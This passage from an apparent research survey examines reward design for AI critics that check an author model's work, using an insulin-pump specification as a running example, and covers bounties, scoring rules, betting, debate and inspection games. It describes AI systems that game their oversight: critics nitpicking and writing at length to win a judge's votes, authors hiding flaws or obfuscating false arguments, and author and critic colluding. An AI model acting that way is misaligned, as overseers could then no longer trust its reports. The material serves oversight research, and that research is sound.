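Bounty platforms have tried other ways of discouraging bad reports, such as a deposit that the critic forfeits after a false alarm. The deposit produces the same threshold for reporting as a fine of the same size. It can exclude people who don't have the money in advance, but for a model in training, a deposit and a fine are identical.

A cap on the number of reports protects the checker from too many reports and pushes the critic to rank its suspicions, but it doesn't set a fixed threshold for reporting. With a cap of five, a critic with only two good suspicions should fill the other three places with guesses, while a critic with eight has to leave three out.

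Laszka and colleagues also analyse a minimum accuracy rule, under which a hunter may take part only if a given share of its reports is valid. If half of a critic's suspicions are real and the minimum is three quarters, the critic must check two thirds of its suspicions before reporting. It could also meet the minimum by reporting three trivial contradictions for every wild guess. Laszka and colleagues warn that a strict minimum reduces the number of valid reports as well as invalid ones, and suggest paying hunters directly for accuracy, so that each can choose how much checking to do. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated bug finders, used accuracy as a multiplier on the score.

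The strictest rule is to accept only reports that come with a proof. That is easy for contradictory clauses, because the solver's output is the proof, but it can be too hard for other flaws. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites the security company GitGuardian, which reported leaked private keys but earned no bounty because reviewers demanded a demonstration that would have amounted to an attack. A critic that suspects the overdose clause faces much the same problem.

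### When the rules drive searchers away

Penalties and proof requirements can also reduce the number of people who search. Oyama and colleagues study this effect by extending the model in *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024). In the original model, a software vendor announces its bounties, then ethical hackers and criminals race to find the same severe flaws. Only the first finder gains anything. Each hacker chooses how hard to search, at a cost that grows with the square of the effort. The vendor's best bounty rises by half of any increase in the loss from a breach, and falls by half of any increase in the reputation that an ethical hacker earns from a find. Gal-Or and colleagues fix the number of hackers in their main analysis and assume that reading reports costs the vendor nothing.

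Oyama and colleagues add both missing pieces. They treat deposits, caps, identity checks and proof requirements as a single entry cost, called friction, that only ethical hackers pay. Ethical hackers join until the expected payoff from searching equals the friction. The vendor also pays a checking cost proportional to the total search effort.

In their base calibration there are 10 criminals, and friction rises by about 36 per cent while the bounty stays the same. The pool of experts shrinks from 25.81 to 8.79. Those who remain face fewer rivals and search about 17 per cent harder, but total search effort still falls by 60 per cent. Criminals win more of the races, so breach damage rises, while the vendor spends less on bounties and checking. If checking is free, the vendor's total cost rises from 13.10 to 14.28. If each unit of search effort costs more than about 0.21 to check, the higher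 friction lowers the vendor's total cost. This threshold was positive in all 14 sets of parameters they tried, and higher for vendors with more to lose from a breach. In five of the sets, however, the vendor benefited only because every expert had left and there were no reports to check.

A platform could easily overlook the harm, because the figures per researcher improve even though the software gets less scrutiny. Each remaining expert's chance of being the first to find a flaw rises from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent.

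Several of the assumptions fit AI critics badly:

- **Voluntary entry.** The pool of AI critics would shrink only if outside companies supplied them, or if designers ran fewer of them. Friction would still discourage individual searches that no longer paid.
- **Rivals who search for the same flaws.** Criminals do look for gaps in a security specification. Nobody races the critic to discover that the pump's model leaves out exercise, though patients may be hurt if it stays undiscovered.
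- **Reports in proportion to effort.** A language model can write a hundred reports without searching at all. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that their model contains no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main benefit that anti-spam rules are meant to bring.
- **A fixed bounty.** Designers can change a critic's reward at the next training run. When the vendor in the model adjusts its bounty in response to the friction, it never gains from the friction in the base calibration, because it could have reduced the number of searchers more cheaply by paying less.

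The trade-off between coverage and checking cost does carry over, as does Oyama and colleagues' simple test for vendors. A new rule has certainly helped if it saves more than the loss from one missed flaw multiplied by the drop in valid reports. If a fine saves 12,000 in doctors' time and a missed flaw costs 5,000, the pump's designers can be sure the fine helped if they lose no more than two valid reports. Oyama and colleagues also conclude that a filter for bad reports would beat any barrier to entry if it rarely rejected good ones, but it is difficult to keep those rejections rare.

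### Paying for stated confidence

All these rules force the critic to choose between reporting and silence. Under a moderate penalty, the critic would therefore not report its 30 per cent suspicion about alcohol and skipped meals, although a doctor would want to hear about it. Alternatively, the critic could attach a probability to each suspicion and be rewarded for getting the probability right.

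A scoring rule is proper if a critic can expect its best score by stating what it really believes. Under the quadratic rule, a common example, a critic that states a probability p that a flaw is real receives 2p − p² if it is and loses p² if it is not. With scores multiplied by 100, a critic that is 30 per cent confident expects to gain 9 points by stating 0.3 and to lose 27 by stating 0.9. It earns nothing by staying silent.

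The quadratic rule is equivalent to penalizing false alarms at every threshold and averaging the results. Suppose the designers draw a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 after the critic has stated p. If p is above t, they treat the suspicion as a report, and the critic gains 1 − t if the flaw is real or loses t if it is false. Averaged over all values of t, the critic gains p − p²/2 for a real flaw and loses p²/2 for a false one, which is exactly half the quadratic score. Instead of examining every suspicion, the checker can examine a random tenth of them and multiply those scores by ten, which leaves the critic's expected reward unchanged.

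Honest probabilities may not be useful, because a critic could state the average rate of flaws for every clause without reading any of them. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the condition for searching: the search must cost less than the improvement in the score that the critic expects from it. Suppose a fifth of the clauses contain a flaw, and a search costing 10 points reveals for certain whether a clause has one. On the 100-point scale, stating 0.2 for every clause earns an average of 4 points per clause, while searching earns 20 before the cost. The gain of 16 covers the search. If only one clause in a hundred has a flaw, the gain is about 1 and the scale would have to be about ten times larger to cover the search, so the verifier's dilemma returns under a scoring rule when flaws are rare.

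The choice of rule affects this incentive. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) shows that standard rules such as the quadratic can be very far from optimal. But *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds settings in which the quadratic rule, or a logarithmic one, best encourages people to gather information that takes effort to get. The right rule for a critic depends on how much a search is likely to change its estimate, and designers would have to learn that from trials.

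### Betting at the model's own odds

A critic can challenge a model's probabilities, which no single case can refute, by betting against them. The statistician Glenn Shafer describes the method in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), building on a theory he developed with Vladimir Vovk. Anyone who claims that a probability distribution describes a phenomenon should be willing to sell any payoff at its expected value under that distribution. A challenger who buys payoffs at those prices cannot expect a profit if the distribution is right. If the challenger multiplies its money many times over, either the distribution is wrong or the challenger was very lucky.

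Suppose the pump's model gives a 1 per cent chance that a patient's glucose will fall by more than 15 mg/dL in the next five minutes of exercise, and the critic believes, correctly, that the chance is 5 per cent. The fair odds under the model are 99 to 1. The critic stakes about 4 per cent of its capital on a fall each time. A fall multiplies its capital by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the absence of a fall multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the model is right, the average multiple is

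0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1,

so the critic expects to break even. If the true chance is 5 per cent, the logarithm of its capital grows on average by

0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041

per observation. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so at this rate the critic multiplies its capital by 20 after about 73 observations. It would see three or four falls in that time, where the model predicts fewer than one.

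The multiples are ratios between the critic's probabilities and the model's. Shafer shows that any such bet implies an alternative distribution, and that betting these ratios gives the fastest expected growth if the alternative is true. If the true chance is 2 per cent and the critic exaggerates, betting as though it were 5, its capital shrinks even though the model is wrong by a factor of two. A losing bet is weak evidence that a model is sound, since the critic may have bet on the wrong alternative.

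In training, designers should reward the logarithm of the critic's capital, not the capital itself. A critic trained to maximise expected capital would stake everything on every fall, which multiplies its expected capital by five each time but leaves it with nothing in 95 cases out of 100. The logarithmic reward is a proper scoring rule with the model's own score as its zero point, so the critic earns only by predicting better than the author did. The critic has to place each bet before it can know the outcome. Otherwise, a critic whose training data included the clinic's records could win by remembering them.

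### Paying for significant results

A more familiar approach would reward the critic whenever a statistical test rejects the model at the 5 per cent level. Such a test rejects a correct model 5 times in 100 on average. If the critic runs 20 independent tests on a correct model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

Whether this is profitable depends on the bounty. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that knows its drug does not work. A trial costs $10 million and gives the drug a 5 per cent chance of being approved by mistake. If approval is worth $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million and does not run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million and runs the trial. If there are 20 useless drugs for each effective one, and the trial detects 80 per cent of effective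 drugs, 56 per cent of approvals go to useless drugs.

The same calculation applies to a critic on a smaller scale. With a bounty of 1,000 and a cost of 10 per test, 100 tests of a correct model cost 1,000 and earn about 5,000 from false alarms. Tests on existing data may cost an AI critic almost nothing, so almost any bounty would make such testing profitable.

Bates and colleagues work out which payments remove the temptation. If the agent puts up a stake, its payoff must average no more than the stake whenever the thing tested is worthless. Such a payoff divided by the stake is what statisticians call an e-value, and the bets against the pump's model are examples. A test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate meets the condition if a positive result pays no more than 20 times the stake. At that maximum, a critic that staked 10 on each of 100 worthless claims would spend 1,000 and win back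 about 1,000.

A critic can also exploit ordinary tests by choosing when to stop. If it repeats a 5 per cent test after every new observation and stops when the result is significant, it will almost always succeed in the end, even when the model is right. If it bets against a correct model instead, the chance that its capital ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 1 in 20. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, use this to design prizes that the critic can earn along the way. On a correct model, the expected payment from a prize for reaching *a*-fold evidence is at most 1/*a* of the prize, and these maximum expected payments must add up to no more than the critic's stake. For a stake of 100, designers could offer 100 for twofold evidence, another 100 for fivefold and 600 for twentyfold, since 50 + 20 + 30 = 100.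 The critic could then earn something from a promising but unfinished investigation, but could not expect to profit from noise.

Betting encourages the critic to look for errors that show up often. If the model gives an event a probability of one in a million and the true probability is five in a million, getting twentyfold evidence against the model takes about 740,000 observations, or seven years of five-minute readings from one patient. Giving a range protects the model's author here too. If the model says only that the chance of a rapid fall is between 0 and 3 per cent, the critic has to bet against the 3 per cent, and the number of observations needed rises from 73 to about 520. The betting score doesn't measure harm either, so a common error in harmless readings after breakfast can earn the critic more than a rare but fatal error, unless designers limit the bets to dangerous situations.

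The pump's specification includes no odds. Before a critic could bet against the repeated 14-minute lows, someone would have to state how likely a doctor is to accept them, and the doctor would then have to give a verdict to settle the bet.

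## Theory: opposed and shared rewards for author and critic

The schemes described so far mostly don't change the author's reward. If the author is also being trained, designers can make its reward opposed to the critic's or have the two share a reward.

### Christiano's two teams

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for opposed rewards in *Adversarial collaboration*, an essay on the website Arbital. He imagines employing people much smarter than himself. He can pay them by results for a chip layout, because layouts are easy to test. He can't pay by results when they design an AI that is meant to share his values, because an AI that shared the employees' values instead would behave well whenever he was watching. So he has to read each proposal and pay for the ones that look good, which rewards the employees for being convincing.

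His answer is to hire two teams. Team A proposes an idea, and team B earns its reward by convincing him that the idea is bad. Ideally team B is smarter than team A, has more time and can follow team A's reasoning as it happens. For the insulin pump, team A would be the author of the world model and team B would be the critic.

A clever enough critic could find fault with anything, so Christiano changes the rules. Team A may rebut criticisms or amend its idea over several rounds, and team B has to find a serious flaw, since almost any plan could be slightly better. Team B might still insist that a flaw is grave but too subtle to explain, or try to frighten him. He can then call a tie, which means he doesn't use the idea and neither team earns anything. This keeps a doubtful document out of use without rewarding vague alarm, but it also leaves a critic unrewarded for being right without proof,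 as with the pump's overdose clause.

If team A could earn more from a second proposal after its first was rejected, it might benefit from the rejection. Christiano would therefore hire a new team, A′, for the next attempt. With AI models, a second copy of the author is not a new team if training adds both copies' rewards together and updates the same parameters.

Team A's goal also matters. If A earns its reward for plans that sound good, it has no reason to fix subtle flaws, and the employer may have to reject many plans. If it earns its reward for plans that survive team B's criticism, it will fix some flaws, but it may also learn to write plans whose flaws B can't explain. Christiano suggests adding a better-equipped team C in one of two roles. In the first, C searches for flaws after B has finished, and its findings don't affect A's reward, so A gains nothing by hiding flaws from C.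 In the second, C coaches the employer beforehand while A tries only to make its plans plausible, and C loses if the employer accepts a plan that B later overturns.

### Debate as a reward

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI agents through a zero-sum game. Two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Unlike team B, the agents don't have to attack each other's proposals, and both may give the same answer. The scheme rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

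Debate can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose the pump's author says a doctor would reject 100 of 10,000 simulated glucose curves, and the critic says 400. The author gives a count for each half of the set, the critic picks a half whose count it thinks is wrong, and they divide that half again. After at most 14 divisions they disagree about a single curve, and the doctor judges only that one. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that, for any problem debate can decide, the judge needs to inspect a number of bits that grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size.

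However, the critic has to know which half is wrong, and the original theory assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what is now called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest author can split a false claim into parts so difficult that the critic knows there is a flaw somewhere but cannot find it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents games that an honest debater can win with limited computation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge.

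*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead shifts the burden of proof to the author. The author splits its claim into parts and the critic assigns each part a probability. The author must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the critic wins. This suits a safety proof, where an author that cannot defend its world model should lose. But the method also rejects correct arguments if small changes in the probabilities of their parts would overturn them.

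*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the critic object to such fragile arguments directly. Suppose the author claims that most of 90 studies support the pump's exercise clause, and lists 60 that do. If the claim is false, at most 45 studies support the clause, so at least 15 of the 60 are wrongly listed, and a critic that checks one at random has at least a 25 per cent chance of finding a wrong entry. If the author lists only 46, a single wrong entry could overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check them all to find it. Under the new rules, the critic can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive.

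If a false argument has three levels like the one with 60 studies, the critic's chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1 in 64. About 190 debates would give a 95 per cent chance of exposing the lie, even though the full argument has 729,000 claims at its lowest level. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the prover-estimator game the critic's winning strategy can depend on the author's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

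### Winning over a judge and satisfying a checker

These theorems assume that the judge answers the final question correctly. A judge who decides which side argued better differs from a checker that establishes whether a flaw exists, and an opposed reward increases the difference.

Suppose the critic has searched the pump's model and found nothing. If a solver checks its reports, a false one earns nothing. If a judge checks them instead and accepts 30 per cent of well-written false reports, and a win earns 100, each such report earns 30 on average. The author then also loses reward on correct documents, so training may push it towards documents that are hard to attack, whether or not they are right.

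Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this happen at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model to play both author and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as judge. The author's reward was r, the fraction of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode this, and the critic learned to attack and nitpick just as it did when told to argue against every solution. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Allowing draws, a rule much like Christiano's ties, did not help in preliminary trials.

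People are open to persuasion too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), only two of the eight judgments that rested on inconsistencies in a debater's story favoured the debater who exploited a bias, compared with 63 per cent of the other 188. Eight judgments is a small sample, but the result fits *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that a critic helps an AI judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in that study, so Christiano's first repair may matter less than whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

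Opposed rewards are therefore safest where a checker exists. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, in which hostility between the players does no harm because the rules determine the winner. Similarly, a critic rewarded when the pump's author loses can win only by finding a real contradiction, as long as the solver has no bugs to exploit. When only a doctor can confirm a flaw, designers can at least require the critic to end with one concrete glucose curve, which leaves less room for rhetoric than a general complaint about the specification.

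A judge who only names a winner also encourages a losing debater to gamble. A Go player who is behind starts risky fights, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. Irving and colleagues expect a losing debater to take similar risks, and the debater may look for a subtle but sound argument or may try a lie. They suggest that the judge give a graded score instead, which penalises gambles that make the average result worse.

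### An inspection game

Opposition also affects how hard each side works. Suppose the author saves s by being careless, which always leaves a flaw, and loses L if the critic finds it. The critic pays c to search, always finds a flaw that is there and earns b for it. If the critic always searched, the author would always be careful and searching would be a waste. If the critic never searched, the author would always be careless and searching would pay. In equilibrium each side therefore varies its behaviour, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing:

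chance that the author is careless = c / b

chance that the critic searches = s / L

With c = 10, b = 100, s = 5 and L = 50, 10 per cent of documents contain a flaw and the critic searches 10 per cent of documents. It therefore misses nine tenths of the flaws, which leaves an uncaught flaw in 9 per cent of documents.

| Values | Author careless | Critic searches | Documents with an uncaught flaw |
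|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Author's loss raised to 500 | 10% | 1% | 9.9% |
| Author's loss cut to 10 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Bounty raised to 200 | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Search cost cut to 5 | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |

A harsher penalty makes the author more careful at first. Flaws then become too rare for searching to be worth the critic's effort, so it searches less, and the author grows careless again. The two settle only when flaws are just common enough to justify searching, and that rate depends only on the critic's bounty and the effort a search takes. The author therefore ends up as careless as before while the critic searches less, so slightly more flaws go uncaught.

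Social scientists know this result from the study of crime. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that the best deterrent combines the highest penalty with the least detection effort. According to Spengler's paper on corruption, George Tsebelis replied, from 1989 onwards, that this holds only if the chance of detection is fixed. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilt Tsebelis's game using evidence mainly from the UK and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, though less reliably than rewards for obeying the law.

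Designers of AI training have more control than a government, and can make penalties work again, for example by tying the bounty to the author's loss. In the game that *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) analyses, the inspector collects the fine, and a higher fine does reduce violations. If the pump's critic receives half of what the author loses, raising the loss from 200 to 400 raises the bounty from 100 to 200 and halves the flaw rate to 5 per cent.

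Designers can also fix the critic's search rate. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses inspectors who announce a strategy and commit to it. If the critic properly examines a random 11 per cent of documents, regardless of what it expects to earn, carelessness loses the author 5.5 on average and saves only 5, so the author is always careful. With the rate fixed this way, a harsher penalty lets designers get the same result with fewer searches. They still need planted flaws to keep the critic searching properly. Commitment can also backfire. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) describes a version in which stronger incentives for the inspector to enforce the law lead to more violations.

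Training may also never reach the equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles whose averages equal the equilibrium rates. In small populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the habits, which can't return because nobody is left to copy it from. In simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, crime usually died out when the penalty was either very large or barely above the gain from crime, and survived most often at penalties in between. When inspectors were very few and so changed their habits quickly, the size of the penalty no longer affected the outcome. If crime was initially rare, inspection died out first, and then everyone became a criminal.

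An author that starts out careful and a critic that learns quickly might follow the same path. Irving and colleagues worry that something similar could happen in debate, where both agents become honest and forget how to point out lies, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Training each agent against earlier versions of its opponent can help. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles in their training.

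### The case for a shared reward

An opposed reward gives the author a reason to hide what it knows. Suppose the pump's author thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its exercise clause is wrong. If the critic searches 10 per cent of the time and a discovered flaw lowers the author's reward by 50, staying silent lowers the author's expected reward by 2, while telling the critic where to look lowers it by 20.

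Now suppose that the author and critic both receive the final document's score, which is 100 points lower if the clause is wrong. The author's warning raises the expected score by 36 points, more than the 10 points lost to the search. The critic also has no reason to exaggerate, since a false alarm wastes the author's effort and may lead it to "correct" a clause that was right. The two can share tentative suspicions that neither would mention to an opponent, such as a 30 per cent worry about alcohol and skipped meals.

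Designers can get some of this openness without sharing the whole reward, by penalising the author less for flaws it discloses. If the critic searches 20 per cent of documents, an author that hides a flaw loses 10 on average. A penalty of 7 for each disclosed flaw therefore makes disclosure worthwhile, and because it exceeds the 5 that the author saves by being careless, the author still has a reason to be careful. At the original search rate of 10 per cent, an author that hides a flaw loses only 5 on average, so no penalty can encourage both disclosure and care. Achim and Knoepfle (2024) reach a similar arrangement in *Relational enforcement*, for a principal who wants an agent to obey the rules and report its own breaches. The principal inspects periodically, but while the agent is reporting a breach, the principal suspends inspections and fines the agent.

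### What a shared reward costs

A shared reward works only as well as designers can measure the quality of the final document. Suppose a grading model reads the document together with the critic's report, and gives the document 90 if the report mentions no serious flaw and 60 if it mentions one that the author has not fixed. Reporting the flaw then lowers the reward for both author and critic by 30 points, so training will reinforce soft criticism. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly but rejected the idea for a related reason. Because nobody can define honesty in advance, the two could tell consistent lies and both be rewarded. If designers can score the pump's model on patient records that neither AI has seen, the critic gains nothing by staying silent about a flaw in the model's predictions.

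Even with a perfect measurement, the critic has no reason to report flaws that the author cannot fix. For example, a report about the pump's untestable overdose clause earns no reward because it leaves the document unchanged, even though a doctor deciding whether to rely on the proof would want to know about the flaw.

Some schemes reward improvement instead of final quality, so that a critic doesn't get credit for an author who was already good. This gives the pair a reason to start with a poor draft. A pair that raises the score from 40 to 90 gets 50 points, while one that raises it from 85 to 95 gets only 10, despite producing a better document. *MADA-RL* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to train a critic that produces its own answer after seeing several authors' answers. The critic's accuracy reward is twice the difference between its own score and the authors' average. When the critic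 is right, this reward is 1.5 if a quarter of the authors were right and zero if they all were. The authors' average comes from answers collected before the critic's training, so the critic cannot raise its reward by making them worse. Designers who train author and critic together can discourage poor first drafts by scoring the author on them separately. Training a critic on the author's revision raises the same problem.

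### Mixed schemes

Designers can combine the two schemes because their weaknesses differ. The critic could earn a bounty for each flaw that a program confirms and share in the final score for everything else. It would then be rewarded for opposing the author only where a program can check its claim, and it would still have a reason to report suspicions that a doctor must judge. However, the bounty has to exceed whatever the critic loses from its share of the score by reporting a flaw. If reporting an unfixable flaw lowers that share by 150 and the bounty is 100, the critic does better by not reporting it.

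Author and critic could also cooperate on a draft before a second critic, with an opposed reward, looks for flaws in the result. If the pair loses reward for what the second critic finds, it has a reason to be thorough, but also to learn what that critic tends to miss. If it loses nothing, as with Christiano's team C, it has neither incentive. A reasonable compromise might be to penalise the pair for one outside critic's findings and use another only to measure how many flaws remain.

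### Collusion

An opposed reward protects against collusion only if the two sides cannot gain together. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the main rewards, r and 1 − r, always add up to 1, so no arrangement between the two roles can raise their total. With the numbers in the inspection game, however, the author loses 50 and the critic gains 100 when a flaw is discovered, so one model playing both roles would gain by inserting flaws. Raising the author's loss to 200 removes this incentive but cuts the equilibrium search rate to 2.5 per cent, unless designers fix that rate themselves.

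The two sides may also share preferences that don't come from the reward. Christiano warns that team B might go easy on an idea it would like him to accept, and that team A, expecting this, might propose such an idea. He recommends making the rewards large enough that both teams care much more about winning than about which idea he accepts. That is harder to do with AI models, which may have preferences that arose as by-products of training and that nobody has measured. Models with similar training are more likely to share such preferences, and each might predict, without communicating, that the other will let something pass. Using a critic from a different developer reduces this risk, though that critic may still share many of the author's blind spots.

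Adding debaters does not necessarily help. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models debaters who mainly want the human to choose their answer and slightly prefer that the human be wrong. They take turns choosing between two answers, each seeing the earlier choices, and the true answer is slightly easier to argue for. With two debaters, the first has to tell the truth, because if it lied, the second could win alone by telling the truth. With three, two can outweigh the third, so the first lies and the others join it. Any even number of debaters gives the same result as two, and any odd number gives the same result as three. But if the lie is easier to argue for, two debaters will both lie, even if they slightly prefer the human to be right.

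## Experiments with rewards settled by a program or proof checker

In early 2025, language models were far worse at refuting programs than at writing them. For *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 faulty programs from the competition site Codeforces and asked models for an input that would make each one fail. A script confirmed that the problem's rules allowed the input, then compared the faulty program's output with a correct program's. OpenAI's o3-mini did best on this benchmark, called REFUTE. It refuted about 9 per cent of the programs, although its competition rating suggested that it could solve about 48 per cent of the problems from scratch. Showing it the correct program made almost no difference.

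While assembling the benchmark, Sinha and colleagues discarded 21 programs whose authors had inserted errors on purpose. Each program failed only when its input contained one unlikely number. Competitors earn points for breaking other people's programs, so the errors may have been bait. An author could also tell an accomplice the number, which is the kind of collusion that Truebit's deposits discourage.

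### Training on false theorems

A checker that runs this quickly can also supply the reward for training a critic. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* and also measured how the training affected false alarms. They took 6,748 undergraduate theorems, mostly in algebra and number theory, and removed one hypothesis at a time. For example, no number that is even and greater than two is prime. Without "greater than two", the statement is false, because 2 is a counterexample. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro filtered the resulting conjectures and wrote a short Python checker for each. The final collection, SymCE, has 4,707 conjectures.

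The critic answers with one line of Python that describes an example, or with NONE if it gives up. The checker tests whether the example satisfies each remaining hypothesis and whether the conclusion fails. This usually takes about 0.13 seconds.

The critic was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It first learned to imitate correct counterexamples to 1,000 of the conjectures. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it made four attempts at each of 3,506 others. Zouak and colleagues ran this second stage with two different rewards. One gave partial credit:

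reward = 0.25h + 0.65c + 0.10f − 0.30g − u

The other counted only the outcome:

reward = c − u

Here h is the share of remaining hypotheses that the example satisfies. The other letters are each 1 or 0: c is 1 if the conclusion fails, f if the answer has the right format, g if the model gives up, and u if the checker cannot evaluate the answer. For a conjecture with two remaining hypotheses, correctly formatted answers earn the following:

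| Answer | Partial credit | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
| Conclusion fails, but so does one hypothesis | 0.875 | 1 |
| Both hypotheses hold, but so does the conclusion | 0.35 | 0 |
| NONE | −0.20 | 0 |

The second row shows a loophole in the outcome-only formula, which, as published, gives the full reward to an example that breaks a remaining hypothesis. In the example about even numbers, 3 would get the full reward because it is prime, even though it is odd. The final test accepted only valid counterexamples. About a tenth of each trained model's answers on that test made the conclusion fail but also broke a hypothesis.

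### False alarms on true theorems

The final test used 201 false conjectures that the model had not seen in training. Zouak and colleagues also showed it 347 true theorems, once with a prompt in the style used for training and once with a direct question about whether the theorem was true. These are the success rates for their main training run:

| Model | Valid counterexample to a false conjecture | True theorem recognised, training-style prompt | True theorem recognised, direct question |
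|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| After imitation | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Then partial credit | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Then outcome only | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

If the researchers had used only false conjectures, the two rewards would have looked equally good. But a true theorem has no counterexample, so any that the critic reports is a spurious critique. After imitation, the model had learned what counterexamples look like, but not how to tell whether one exists. For example, one theorem says that a sequence of continuous functions has a continuous limit under certain convergence assumptions. The model "refuted" it with the functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1, the standard example of continuous functions with a discontinuous limit, but these functions don't satisfy the theorem's convergence assumptions.

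The recognition rates count unfinished answers as failures, so they do not measure false alarms exactly. When asked directly, the untrained model called only 2.6 per cent of the true theorems false, but it ran out of space before reaching a verdict on 62 per cent. After training by imitation, it called 70 per cent of the true theorems false. If one in five statements is false, a critic that calls 70 per cent of the true ones false will be right in only about 26 per cent of its reports, even if it catches every false statement.

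Under a more lenient scoring rule that accepts any stray "true" or "false" in an unfinished answer, the untrained model recognises 86 per cent of the true theorems with the training-style prompt, more than either trained version, so it is doubtful that reinforcement learning improved on the original model's ability to recognise them. The evidence is much stronger that imitation did damage and that the two rewards differed in effect. Imitation reduced recognition to zero in all four training runs. With the training-style prompt, the outcome-only reward did better in every run, by an average of 33 percentage points. With the direct question, its average lead was only 4 points, and it did worse in one run. Imitation had the same effect on a second model, Google's Gemma-3-4B.

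The outcome-only critic's restraint also led it to give up on 10 per cent of the false conjectures, compared with 2 per cent for the critic trained with partial credit. One of these conjectures gave a formula for the minimal polynomial of √a + √b, the simplest polynomial with this number as a root, but omitted the required condition that a not be a square. The partial-credit critic found the counterexample a = 1, b = 2, while the outcome-only critic answered NONE.

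### Partial credit or the penalty for giving up

Zouak and colleagues attribute the gap in false alarms to partial credit. They argue that the critic learns to always offer an example because one that satisfies some of the hypotheses earns some reward even when the conclusion holds. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because the two rewards also differ in the credit for formatting, the penalty for giving up and the weight on the conclusion.

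The penalty for giving up could well matter more than partial credit. Under the partial-credit reward, a wrong example that satisfies every hypothesis earns 0.35 and NONE earns −0.20. Of the 0.55 difference, 0.25 comes from partial credit and 0.30 from the penalty, while the formatting credit cancels out because both answers receive it. The penalty also acts directly on the behaviour in question, since the critic answers NONE to report that it has found no flaw. Separating the causes would require training versions that change one reward term at a time, and Zouak and colleagues report no such comparison.

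Some of the training conjectures may have been true, because removing a hypothesis does not always make a theorem false. Gemini's own counterexample had passed the checker for only 2,389 of the 4,707 conjectures, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning. For any that were true, the partial-credit reward penalised the right answer.

The outcome-only critic probably learned to give up because of the penalty for answers the checker cannot evaluate. A wrong example and NONE both earn zero, so without that penalty a critic with any chance of success should try. About 5 per cent of the outcome-only critic's answers on the test could not be evaluated, and at that risk giving up is the better choice when the chance of success is below about 5 per cent. A small penalty for wrong examples would give the critic a more direct reason to hold back, but neither reward included one.

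A different kind of partial credit helped in an earlier experiment. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, also removed hypotheses from theorems, and produced about 575,000 candidate problems for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. One model proposed a counterexample and another wrote a proof that it worked. A complete proof earned a reward of 0.8, and a proof that the example violated the removed hypothesis earned another 0.2. Every real counterexample must violate that hypothesis, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. There was no penalty for giving up. The models solved about 49 per cent of held-out problems at the first attempt with this partial credit, compared with 43 per cent without it.

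Li and colleagues' main experiments did not include true theorems, so they cannot show whether partial credit made false alarms more common. False alarms do little harm when Lean checks the reports, because Lean would reject them, but they waste a doctor's time when a doctor has to read the reports.

### Artificial and natural flaws

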